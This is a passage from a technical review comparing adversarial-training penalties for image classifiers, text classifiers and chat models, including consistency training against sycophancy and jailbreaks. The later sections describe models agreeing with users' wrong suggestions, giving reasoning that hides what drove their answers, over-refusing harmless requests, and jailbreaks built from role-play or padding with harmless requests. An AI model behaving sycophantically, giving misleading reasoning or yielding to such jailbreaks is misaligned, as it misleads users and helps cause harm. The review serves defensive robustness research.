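|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 3), same probabilities | 27 | 0 | 0.229 |
| (1, 0.5, 0), half the size | 1.25 | 0.060 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0), different decision | 2 | 0.421 | 0.4 |

The squared distance is largest for the pair with identical probabilities and much smaller for the pair with different decisions. The normalised distance, like KL, is largest for the pair with different decisions, but it still penalises a constant shift that has no effect on the probabilities.

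He and colleagues added their penalty to plain adversarial training with ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.33% to 46.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.85% to 24.82% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy rose by about half a point. In the text they report gains of 0.37 and 1.62 points, but the figures in their results table give 0.27 and 0.97. If the test used all 10,000 images, the CIFAR-10 gain is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7 points.

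They also compared the penalty with TRADES inside PIAT, their framework, which mixes the network's weights with those from the previous epoch. These results are for WRN-32-10:

| Method within PIAT | CIFAR-10, clean → AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean → AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.56% → 48.35% | 60.09% → 29.47% |
| TRADES | 82.08% → 53.73% | 59.78% → 29.25% |
| Normalised penalty | 85.04% → 53.83% | 61.04% → 30.07% |

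On CIFAR-10, the normalised penalty matches TRADES in robustness, and its clean accuracy is 3.0 points higher. This improvement can't be attributed to the distance alone, because the normalised version also applies its label loss to the adversarial image and uses MART's factor. Under AutoAttack, both penalties gain more than five points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the normalised penalty gains only 0.6 points and TRADES loses 0.2. The CIFAR-10 network without a penalty may therefore have been poorly trained.

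KL and squared distance are also less different than they look. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL loss is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels, a result that Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, take up again. The equivalence concerns gradients and follows from those in TRADES. With $d_k = z_k - z'_k$, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the clean logit of class $k$ is

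$$p_k \sum_j p_j\,(d_k - d_j)$$

The following squared error has the same gradient, provided that the weights $p_j p_k$ and the adversarial logits stay fixed:

$$\frac{1}{4} \sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\,(d_j - d_k)^2$$

On the clean side, KL thus acts like ALP's squared distance with two changes. It compares the gaps between logits, so adding a constant to all the logits changes nothing, and it weights each pair of classes by their probabilities. When the clean prediction is confident, these weights are all close to zero, so the squared part has little effect. On the adversarial side, KL acts as a cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label.

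If training treats the clean prediction as a constant, the squared part has no effect. Cui and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a limitation and change the loss to remove it. The modified TRADES that stops the gradient through the clean prediction loses the squared part. However, it also separates the batch normalisation statistics, which had a large effect on its own in Xie and Yuille's experiments.

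Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, combined both distances. Their method trains a small guide network on clean images alongside the larger target network, and the target learns to match the guide's clean predictions on adversarial images. One term measures the squared error and another, with weight $\alpha$, the KL divergence. A further term, with weight $\beta$, compares the two networks' predictions on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, they found:

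| Version | Clean accuracy | 50 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ | 88.35% | 53.85% | 52.80% |
| $\alpha = 20$, $\beta = 1$ | 86.48% | 55.74% | 53.52% |
| $\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 1$ | 85.87% | 56.50% | 53.87% |
| $\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 20$ | 86.00% | 56.60% | 54.04% |
| $\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 20$, new training attack | 85.68% | 56.73% | 54.65% |

Adding the KL term with a weight of 30 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. This resembles the effect of raising the penalty weight in TRADES. To show that KL itself is better than squared error, Liu and colleagues would have needed to train a network with a larger weight on the squared error and no KL term.

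### The training attack and the position of the label loss

The last row of the D2R table changes only how training generates its adversarial images. The new attack maximises the KL divergence between the target network's adversarial prediction and the guide's clean prediction. This change raised accuracy by 0.6 points under AutoAttack, 1.0 point under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.1 points under PGD, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. The benefit is uncertain because these are probably single runs, and 0.6 points is about one standard error if the test set had 10,000 images.

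D2R's ablation is evidence that the choice of training attack can matter about as much as the choice of penalty. However, it does not compare the label-loss attack used in plain adversarial training with the divergence attack used in TRADES. The choice between these two should matter most for images that are hard for the model to classify.

The position of the label loss has a clearer effect. In *PRBench*, moving ALP's label loss from the adversarial to the clean image raised clean accuracy by 7.5 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points. Robustness should have fallen according to the argument about misclassified images, but the experiment used CIFAR-10, where such images are relatively rare.

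The share of clean images, the number of training attack steps and label smoothing have the clearest individual effects, and none of them requires a pair penalty. Logit size also has a measurable effect, but only under an attack that overstates ALP's gain. For TRADES, these comparisons do not separate the effects of the attack objective, the soft target and the position of the label loss. Four networks with the same KL penalty and weight, one for each combination of the two attacks with a label loss on the clean or the adversarial image, would separate the effect of the attack from that of the label loss's position. A fifth network, trained against the label-loss attack with smoothed labels and no penalty, would indicate how much of the remaining gain requires a pair of predictions.

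## Extra data and public leaderboards

The retraining experiments described so far trained both methods only on the dataset's own labelled images. Adding half a million unlabelled images raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7.5 percentage points with either method, and TRADES stays about one point ahead of plain adversarial training. Networks trained with a pair penalty have taken many of the top places on a public leaderboard, but they differ from lower-ranked networks in so many other ways that their rank is weak evidence for the penalty.

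### Stability and pseudo-labels

The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so training can apply it to any image. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) explained in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* why this might help. Most of the robust error of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network comes from unstable predictions around images it otherwise classifies correctly, and a network can learn stability from unlabelled images.

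Plain adversarial training can also use unlabelled images. An ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, predicts a class for each new image, and adversarial training treats this pseudo-label as true. A wrong pseudo-label does limited damage. If the classifier labels a deer as a horse, the network learns something false about deer, but it still learns to give the same answer for every permitted perturbation of the image.

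Uesato and colleagues tested pseudo-labels from classifiers of varying quality. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images.

Some theory also supports using unlabelled data. In a simple problem with two classes of normally distributed points, robust classification requires many more examples than ordinary classification. Uesato and colleagues proved that nearly all of the extra examples can be unlabelled, as did Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. The first two proofs use pseudo-labels and no pair penalty, so they support collecting more data but give no reason to prefer TRADES.

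### The 2019 experiments with unlabelled images

Uesato and colleagues compared three ways of using unlabelled images. The first applied only a KL penalty to them, the second used plain adversarial training with pseudo-labels, and the third summed the two losses. In the main CIFAR-10 test, they kept the labels of 4,000 images and removed those of another 32,000.

Under a 20-step attack, training on the labelled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy, and the penalty alone raised this to 45.4%. Pseudo-labels did significantly better than the penalty, and combining the two did best, at 54.1%, compared with 55.5% for a network trained with all the true labels. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the penalty alone performed about as well as pseudo-labels.

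According to the paper, unlabelled images provided over 95% of the improvement available from labelled ones. That figure seems to come from dividing the accuracy with unlabelled images by the accuracy with labelled ones. Measured as improvement over the 32.5% baseline, the share is 94% on CIFAR-10, and the equivalent share on SVHN is 91%.

The combination beat pseudo-labels alone, which is direct evidence for adding a pair penalty, but the 20-step attack may have exaggerated the gain. Uesato and colleagues also trained a 34-layer network on all of CIFAR-10 plus 200,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web pictures that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. This network beat the published TRADES network by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted, which attacks towards each wrong class in turn and keeps the worst result.

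Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images from the same collection and used the TRADES loss throughout. They tried the penalty alone on the new images, then the full loss with pseudo-labels from a classifier with 96% clean accuracy. These are their results for WRN-28-10 under 40 steps of PGD with five restarts:

| Use of the extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, with early stopping | 84.5% | 54.1% |
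| Penalty without labels | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| TRADES loss with pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The penalty alone achieved less than a third of the gain in robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robust network never becomes accurate enough on clean images for its own predictions to be good training targets. It classified about 83% of clean test images correctly, while the separate classifier got 96% right. This is the weakness of the TRADES target described earlier, and pseudo-labels reduce it by giving the clean prediction a better target.

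The penalty can also fail completely on unlabelled images. When Uesato and colleagues let its gradient flow through both the clean and adversarial predictions and used no pseudo-labels, the network learned to give every class the same probability on those images, which makes the penalty zero. Treating the clean prediction as a constant prevented this. Carmon and colleagues did not need this fix, so the problem probably depends on other training settings.

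SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, so Carmon and colleagues could check how much the true labels mattered. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, adding these images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than their true labels.

Extra data also reduced robust overfitting. The robust accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fell late in training unless the training set included the 500,000 extra images. If a pair penalty helps partly by limiting overfitting, its advantage might shrink as the training set grows.

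### TRADES and plain training on the same extra images

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used both methods to train models with and without the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues had selected. Both methods used WRN-28-10, the same weight decay, ten attack steps, early stopping on a separate validation set, and the same pseudo-labels for the extra images.

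They also swapped the two training attacks, which separates the effect of the attack from that of the loss. Earlier papers' ablations of TRADES had not separated the two. The last row shows plain adversarial training with a larger training $\varepsilon$. All tests used $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and combined two attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

| Loss | Quantity the training attack maximises | CIFAR-10 only, clean → robust | With extra images, clean → robust |
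|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Label loss | 84.85% → 50.80% | 90.93% → 58.41% |
| Plain | KL divergence | 88.21% → 48.53% | 91.86% → 56.89% |
| TRADES | Label loss | 83.01% → 52.76% | 89.12% → 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% → 51.91% | 88.36% → 59.45% |
| Plain, $\varepsilon = 9.6/255$ | Label loss | 83.60% → 51.81% | 89.39% → 58.77% |

In their standard forms, TRADES leads plain training by 1.11 points without the extra images and by 1.04 points with them. These leads differ by much less than the variation between runs. The lead is probably real, since it is about four times the spread that Gowal and colleagues report for ten plain networks. They kept the better of two TRADES networks, but with that spread the choice would add only about 0.1 points on average. TRADES had lower clean accuracy than plain training, by 2.1 points without the extra images and 2.6 points with them.

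With the extra data, TRADES's lead falls from 1.96 points to 0.57 when both methods train against the label-loss attack, and from 3.38 to 2.56 when both train against the KL attack. These comparisons fit the idea that the penalty partly compensates for a shortage of data. But they do not measure the penalty by itself, because changing the loss from plain to TRADES also moves the label loss from the adversarial image to the clean one.

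Plain adversarial training also becomes more robust when its training attacks use the larger $\varepsilon$. Without extra images, it then comes within 0.10 points of TRADES in robust accuracy and has 0.9 points more clean accuracy. With the extra images, it is 0.68 points behind in robust accuracy and 1.0 point ahead in clean accuracy. The two methods' training attacks have different budgets here, but the comparison is still useful for choosing between them because a larger $\varepsilon$ adds no computation. Gowal and colleagues saw no similar benefit for TRADES from a larger $\varepsilon$.

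TRADES stays ahead in all of these comparisons, but whether its lead grows or shrinks with more data depends on which versions are compared. These results come from one architecture and one dataset.

The test attack again affected the result. Under 40 steps of PGD on the difference between logits, plain training with the extra images was 0.35 points ahead of TRADES. By contrast, 20 steps of PGD overstated the robustness of one large MART network, which scored 71.08% under that attack but only 60.63% under the stronger ones. On WRN-28-10 with extra images, MART was 0.2 points less robust than plain training.

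Small decisions about the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select and label 500,000 images, plain adversarial training gained 0.7 points. Drawing 70% rather than half of each batch from the extra images added 0.95 points. A group that changed both its loss and its image selection could easily credit the gain to the wrong one.

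### Images from generative models

The supply of suitable web images is limited. When Gowal and colleagues doubled their own selection from 500,000 images to a million, robust accuracy fell from 59.12% to 58.89%, probably because the additional images were less relevant to the ten classes. A generative model can produce new images without this limit, and if it generates each image for a chosen class, no separate classifier has to predict the label.

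*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an unofficial list of results, reports that the paper's WRN-70-16 network has a robust accuracy of 70.7% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A 2021 network with the same architecture is listed at 66.1%, and another 2023 network ranks first at 71.1%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses scaling laws, which estimate how results change with resources such as data, model size and computation.

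The 4.6-point rise between the two networks with the same architecture is several times as large as TRADES's lead in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. But the rise cannot be attributed to a pair penalty unless someone trains the same network on the same generated images without the penalty.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, supplemented by attacks designed for particular defences. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench* (2020), draws on more than 120 evaluations and aims to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. In late 2020, the leaderboard covered only CIFAR-10, so it offered no evidence about ImageNet. The table shows selected entries from that time for $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

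| Rank | Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Pair penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% | TRADES |
| 2 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% | TRADES |
| 5 | Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% | TRADES |
| 6 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% | TRADES |
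| 9 | MART, WRN-28-10 | Yes | 87.50% | 56.29% | Weighted KL |
| 11 | Uesato and colleagues | Yes | 86.46% | 56.03% | KL with adversarial label loss |
| 13 | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | No | 86.43% | 54.39% | TRADES |
| 17 | Rice and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | No | 85.34% | 53.42% | None |
| 19 | Original TRADES, WRN-34-10 | No | 84.92% | 53.08% | TRADES |

At least six of the top nine networks were trained with a penalty on differences between clean and adversarial predictions, while Rice and colleagues' network, which used plain adversarial training, ranked 17th. But the original TRADES network, which also used the penalty, ranked 19th, so the penalty is not what separates the top networks from the rest.

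The experiments of Gowal and colleagues make it possible to trace the first-place result back to a plain WRN-28-10 with 50.8% robust accuracy:

| Change | Robust accuracy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 58.41% | 7.6 points |
| Switch to TRADES | 59.45% | 1.0 |
| Average the weights, change the activation function, data mix and learning-rate schedule | 62.76% | 3.3 |
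| Enlarge the network to WRN-70-16 | 65.87% | 3.1 |

TRADES accounts for about 7% of the total gain of 15 points. The exact share would depend on the order in which the changes were made, but the extra data and the larger network clearly contributed much more. The larger network also needs more computing time. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 took about four hours to reach peak accuracy, compared with an hour and a quarter for WRN-28-10.

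The leaderboard entries are also not independent tests of the penalty. Carmon et al. built on the published TRADES code, and Gowal et al. then combined the TRADES loss with Carmon et al.'s images. Researchers who want to set a record have good reason to start from the current leader's method, so a loss can become common among the top entries because an early leader used it.

The leaderboard also omits most of the networks that researchers train. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150, of which four appeared in this ranking. Their plain WRN-28-10 with extra data did not appear, although its 58.41% would have placed it sixth.

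## Language models: matching answers to clean and altered prompts

The results above all come from image classifiers. Researchers have also used pair penalties to train text classifiers on slightly perturbed inputs and, more recently, chat models on misleading or manipulative prompts. The text classifiers mostly gained accuracy on ordinary text, which is not the same as robustness. The chat models became much harder to manipulate with the prompts in fixed test sets, but so did models trained on fixed answers from an older model. Neither approach was consistently better.

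### Text as an input

A pixel can change by one brightness level, but there is no equally small step from the word "cat" to another word. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers turn the embeddings into more lists of numbers, called activations, and then into an output. An attack can alter the wording, the embeddings or the activations.

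PGD needs almost no changes to work on embeddings. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, chose to perturb embeddings because it is hard to replace words without changing the correct label. A word's meaning depends on its context, so only human readers can reliably check a replacement. *FreeLB* argues that an attacker who can change embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change words, but this is true only if the permitted perturbations are large enough to reach the embeddings of other words.

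Labels are also less clear-cut for text. Models such as BERT learn from text with some words hidden, and the label is the hidden word. If the last word of "The cat slept on the sofa" is hidden, "bed" would be just as good an answer, but a label loss counts it as wrong. A pair penalty only requires the model to give "sofa" and "bed" each roughly the same probability after the perturbation as before. A chat model has even more acceptable answers, since it can refuse a request or explain a fact in many ways.

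### Perturbed embeddings with labels or a pair penalty

FreeLB trains on perturbed embeddings with their true labels. Like plain adversarial training, it takes $K$ gradient steps to increase the label loss, but instead of using only the final perturbation, it averages the loss over $K$ perturbations $\delta_t$ found along the way:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(X+\delta_t)\big)$$

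Here $X$ is the list of embeddings and $f$ is the model. The averaging adds almost no computation, because the backward pass already required for each attack step can also provide the gradient for the weights.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, use the label only for the clean input, as TRADES does, and add a penalty on the difference between the clean prediction $p$ and the perturbed prediction $q$:

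$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p) + \lambda_s \max_{\tilde{x}} \left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)\right]$$

The sum of the two divergences is the same whichever prediction comes first. SMART's second component uses only clean text. It penalises the difference between the model's current predictions and those of a running average of its earlier versions, which prevents abrupt changes during fine-tuning.

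SMART's attack takes a single step and can change each embedding value by at most 0.00001. The step size is a hundred times this limit, so a value reaches the limit in one step if its gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest. The limit is almost certainly far too small for the attack to turn one word into another.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind D2R, use the same kind of penalty in ALUM, the method they present in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. They apply it during both pre-training, when the model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning for a particular task. ALUM also takes one attack step and has the same limit of 0.00001. Its penalty weight is 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

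### Comparisons at equal numbers of steps

Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with ordinary PGD training at the same step size and number of steps. Both methods use labels, so this comparison does not test a pair penalty. Jiang and colleagues later listed these results next to their own. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, a model with 356 million parameters, on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Scores for CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

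| Training method | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.2 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 92.4 |
| PGD with labels | 90.5 | 94.9 | 92.5 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 69.7 | 92.4 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 71.1 | 92.7 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 95.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 70.6 | 92.8 |

SMART is ahead of FreeLB on five of the seven tasks, mostly by less than a point. The comparison on an eighth task, MRPC, is unclear because Zhu and colleagues label FreeLB's 91.4 as accuracy, while Jiang and colleagues list it as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. SMART has an F1 score of 92.1 and an accuracy of 89.2%, so it is ahead only if FreeLB's figure is an F1 score.

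The two methods did not use the same number of steps. SMART takes one, whereas FreeLB took three in the runs on RTE, CoLA and MRPC. SMART's lead is more impressive for that, but it also has its second component, which FreeLB lacks. Jiang and colleagues tested the two components separately on BERT-base, a smaller model:

| Version | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
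| Limit on abrupt changes only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Pair penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Both | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |

On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the pair penalty alone gives 0.9 of the 1.1-point gain. On RTE, which has only 2,500, the version without perturbed inputs gains 7.3 of the 7.7 points. Either component seems to prevent overfitting on such a small dataset. SMART's largest lead over FreeLB, 3.9 points, is also on RTE, so that lead may have little to do with the pair penalty.

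Liu and colleagues state that the pair penalty works better than adversarial training with labels, especially when labels are noisy. Their evidence is that pre-training benefits from a larger penalty weight. This suggests that the penalty is useful, but they give no results for a label-based version of ALUM. None of the three papers includes a direct test, which would train both versions with the same limit and number of steps.

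### Ordinary accuracy and robustness in text classifiers

The GLUE results measure accuracy on ordinary text, so they are not evidence that a model can withstand an attack. They show that training on perturbed embeddings can improve generalisation, whereas adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. This difference may be partly because the embedding perturbations are tiny, and a model loses little accuracy by learning to resist them.

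Zhu and colleagues attacked their models with 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings and recorded the largest increase in loss. On CoLA, the median increase was 0.0006 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 for PGD training and 0.0001 for FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest increase on RTE and MRPC. The test included only examples that every model classified correctly, so it does not measure robust accuracy. None of the models was trained with a pair penalty.

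SMART and ALUM have results only on fixed sets of difficult examples. One such set, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Both methods raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy by just over seven points, to about 57%. The baseline model had no adversarial training, so a label-based method might have gained as much.

A better-controlled experiment gave a standard BERT model extra pre-training, so that its training took about as long as ALUM's. The standard model's F1 score was 89.6 on questions about ordinary passages and 56.2 when the passages contained distracting sentences, compared with 90.8 and 60.4 for ALUM. ALUM's lead is larger on the altered passages, but there was also more room for improvement there. ALUM closes about 12% of the standard model's gap to a perfect score on ordinary passages and 10% on altered ones, as we would expect if it had made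 the model better at answering questions in general.

### A chat model's clean answer as the target

Chat models may answer a question correctly on its own but agree with a wrong answer when the user suggests one, which researchers call sycophancy. Jailbreak prompts surround a harmful request with text that gets the model to answer it instead of refusing. In both cases, the model often behaves well without the extra text.

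Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, use the good behaviour as training data. Their method, BCT, works as follows:

1. The model answers a clean question, often with step-by-step reasoning.
2. A program adds misleading text to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. It chooses the suggested option at random, so the suggestion is sometimes right.
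3. Fine-tuning trains the model to give its original answer, word for word, to the altered question.

If $x_0$ is the clean prompt, $x$ the altered one and $y$ the answer that the initial model $\pi_{\theta_0}$ gave to $x_0$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes it. This looks like ordinary training with a label, but on average it is a pair penalty. Averaging over all the answers that the initial model might give turns the loss into

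$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + H\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ does not depend on the weights being trained, so BCT in effect minimises only the divergence. TRADES minimises the same kind of divergence, but BCT's target comes from the initial model and stays fixed. Training therefore cannot make the two answers agree by making the target worse. BCT also has no label loss on clean prompts to correct a wrong target.

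Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such examples, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own answers. They used only suggested answers in training and tested nine kinds of misleading text on new question sets. They trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

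| Misleading feature | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The paper's headline reduction of 37% on unfamiliar kinds of misleading text compares BCT with the original model. Compared with the control, the reduction is about 28%, which better estimates the effect of pairing the prompts. BCT did not make the model more consistent across all irrelevant changes to a prompt. When Chua and colleagues rephrased the questions, the BCT model's answers varied as much as the control's and slightly more than the original model's.

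Training slightly reduced accuracy on clean questions, from 62.9% to 61.5%, though the control fell further, to 61.1%. The BCT model's accuracy also fell on tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistake, from 52.4% to 45.0%, presumably because it had learned to ignore some text that it should have followed.

The control separates the effect of pairing from that of extra training, but it does not test whether the model's own answer is a better target than a correct answer from another source. That test would be the counterpart of comparing TRADES with plain adversarial training.

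### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on newer models and introduced activation consistency training, or ACT. While BCT trains the model to write the same answer, ACT trains it to process the prompt in the same way before it starts to answer. With $h_{t,l}$ for the activations at token $t$ after layer $l$, the loss is the average over tokens and layers of

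$$\big\lVert h_{t,l}(x;\theta) - h_{t,l}(x_0;\theta_0) \big\rVert^2$$

This is a squared distance like ALP's, but the clean side is fixed, so the model cannot reduce it by shrinking both sets of numbers.

The clean and altered prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares only the tokens they share at the end. If a user writes "I like answer A" before a question, the shared part is the whole question. If the extra text comes after the request, little is left to compare beyond the end-of-text marker. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues tried to match all token positions.

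Before training anything, they tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the model while it read the altered one. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. When they copied activations from a single layer, the rate was only 65%.

BCT and ACT appear to change models in different ways. In an experiment with Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to the clean and altered prompts more similar but made its activations less similar. ACT made the activations more similar but hardly reduced the BCT loss. Similar answers therefore do not show that the model processes the two prompts in the same way.

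### Comparison with fixed answers

Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on altered prompts paired with fixed answers from an older model. This baseline is the closest test of whether a model's own answer to the clean prompt is the better target. Another baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the altered prompt as the rejected one, so DPO also uses the clean answer as a target.

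For sycophancy, they used multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. They also measured accuracy on unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Each cell gives resistance to the suggestion first, then ordinary accuracy:

| Training method | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8%, 81.4% | 86.0%, 90.3% |
| Fixed answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.0%, 79.7% | 81.4%, 66.4% |
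| DPO | 72.5%, 82.9% | 73.0%, 89.6% |
| ACT | 80.1%, 83.3% | 86.7%, 87.8% |
| BCT | 79.5%, 82.3% | 89.2%, 89.1% |

BCT and ACT did better than training on fixed answers on both models. But the fixed answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and copying them lowered Gemini's ordinary accuracy by 24 points. The result is a good reason not to train on a weaker model's answers, but it does not show that fixed answers are bad in general. Irpan and colleagues did not try using the known correct answers to multiple-choice questions as targets.

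The jailbreak experiments are a fairer test because the fixed answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. The training data consisted of harmful requests with several kinds of added text, such as role-play instructions or a long list of harmless requests around the harmful one. Attack success is the share of altered harmful requests that the model fulfils. To measure over-refusal, Irpan and colleagues also counted how often the models answered harmless requests that merely look harmful. Each cell gives attack success first, then the share of harmless requests answered, both averaged over two test sets and rounded:

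| Training method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 94% | 66%, 95% | 58%, 94% |
| Fixed answers from an older model | 11%, 83% | 12%, 77% | 13%, 85% |
| DPO | 22%, 89% | 10%, 81% | 6%, 74% |
| ACT | 58%, 95% | 48%, 97% | 38%, 88% |
| BCT | 27%, 89% | 15%, 91% | 6%, 76% |

Compared with fixed answers, BCT raises both attack success and the share of harmless requests answered on the two Gemma models, and lowers both on Gemini. The methods may simply have reached different points on a similar trade-off, as TRADES does with different penalty weights. BCT looks like the better compromise on Gemma 3 27B, where attack success is 3 percentage points higher than with fixed answers but the share of harmless requests answered is 15 points higher.

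ACT prevents far fewer jailbreaks than BCT but causes less over-refusal. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT reduced attack success by 18 points without any loss on harmless requests. Using ACT and BCT together on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

The over-refusal figures are imprecise because the two test sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. A Gemini model judged the answers. When the researchers checked difficult cases, they agreed with only 79% of its judgements about refusals of harmless requests. Gemini judged only whether a model refused, so an unhelpful answer counted as an answer. On MMLU, models trained with BCT against jailbreaks were 0.5 to 1.6 points more accurate than those trained on fixed answers.

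### Wrong and harmful clean answers

Consistency training has a problem similar to TRADES's problem with misclassified images. If the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer to the altered prompt. GPT-3.5 answered 62.9% of Chua and colleagues' clean test questions correctly. If the training questions were equally hard, more than a third of the target answers were wrong.

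Chua and colleagues accept this because they want a model's stated reasoning to reflect what determines its answer. If a model argues for B only because the user suggested B, and never mentions the suggestion, its explanation is misleading even if B is right. For this purpose, consistency matters more than correctness, and consistency is easier to check when nobody knows the right answer. This argument is reasonable for sycophancy but not for harmful requests, where a consistently harmful answer is no improvement.

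Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. They therefore kept only requests that the initial model refused in their clean form and answered in their altered form, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. This filter prevents training from copying harmful answers, but it requires judging each answer, which is a kind of labelling. It also removes every request that the model fulfils even without a jailbreak. Training on fixed refusals could correct the model's behaviour on those requests, which is not possible with the model's own answers.

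A later paper, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, cites work by Africa and Mani (2026) showing that consistency training can worsen misalignment that a model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which studies both BCT and ACT, makes the same point in its title.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

As used by Chua et al. and Irpan et al., BCT and ACT are not strictly adversarial training, because no attack runs against the current weights during training. Chua et al. added misleading text without searching for the most effective wording. Irpan et al. selected jailbreaks that worked against the initial model, then kept that set fixed. They present not needing an adversarial search as an advantage because it makes training simpler.

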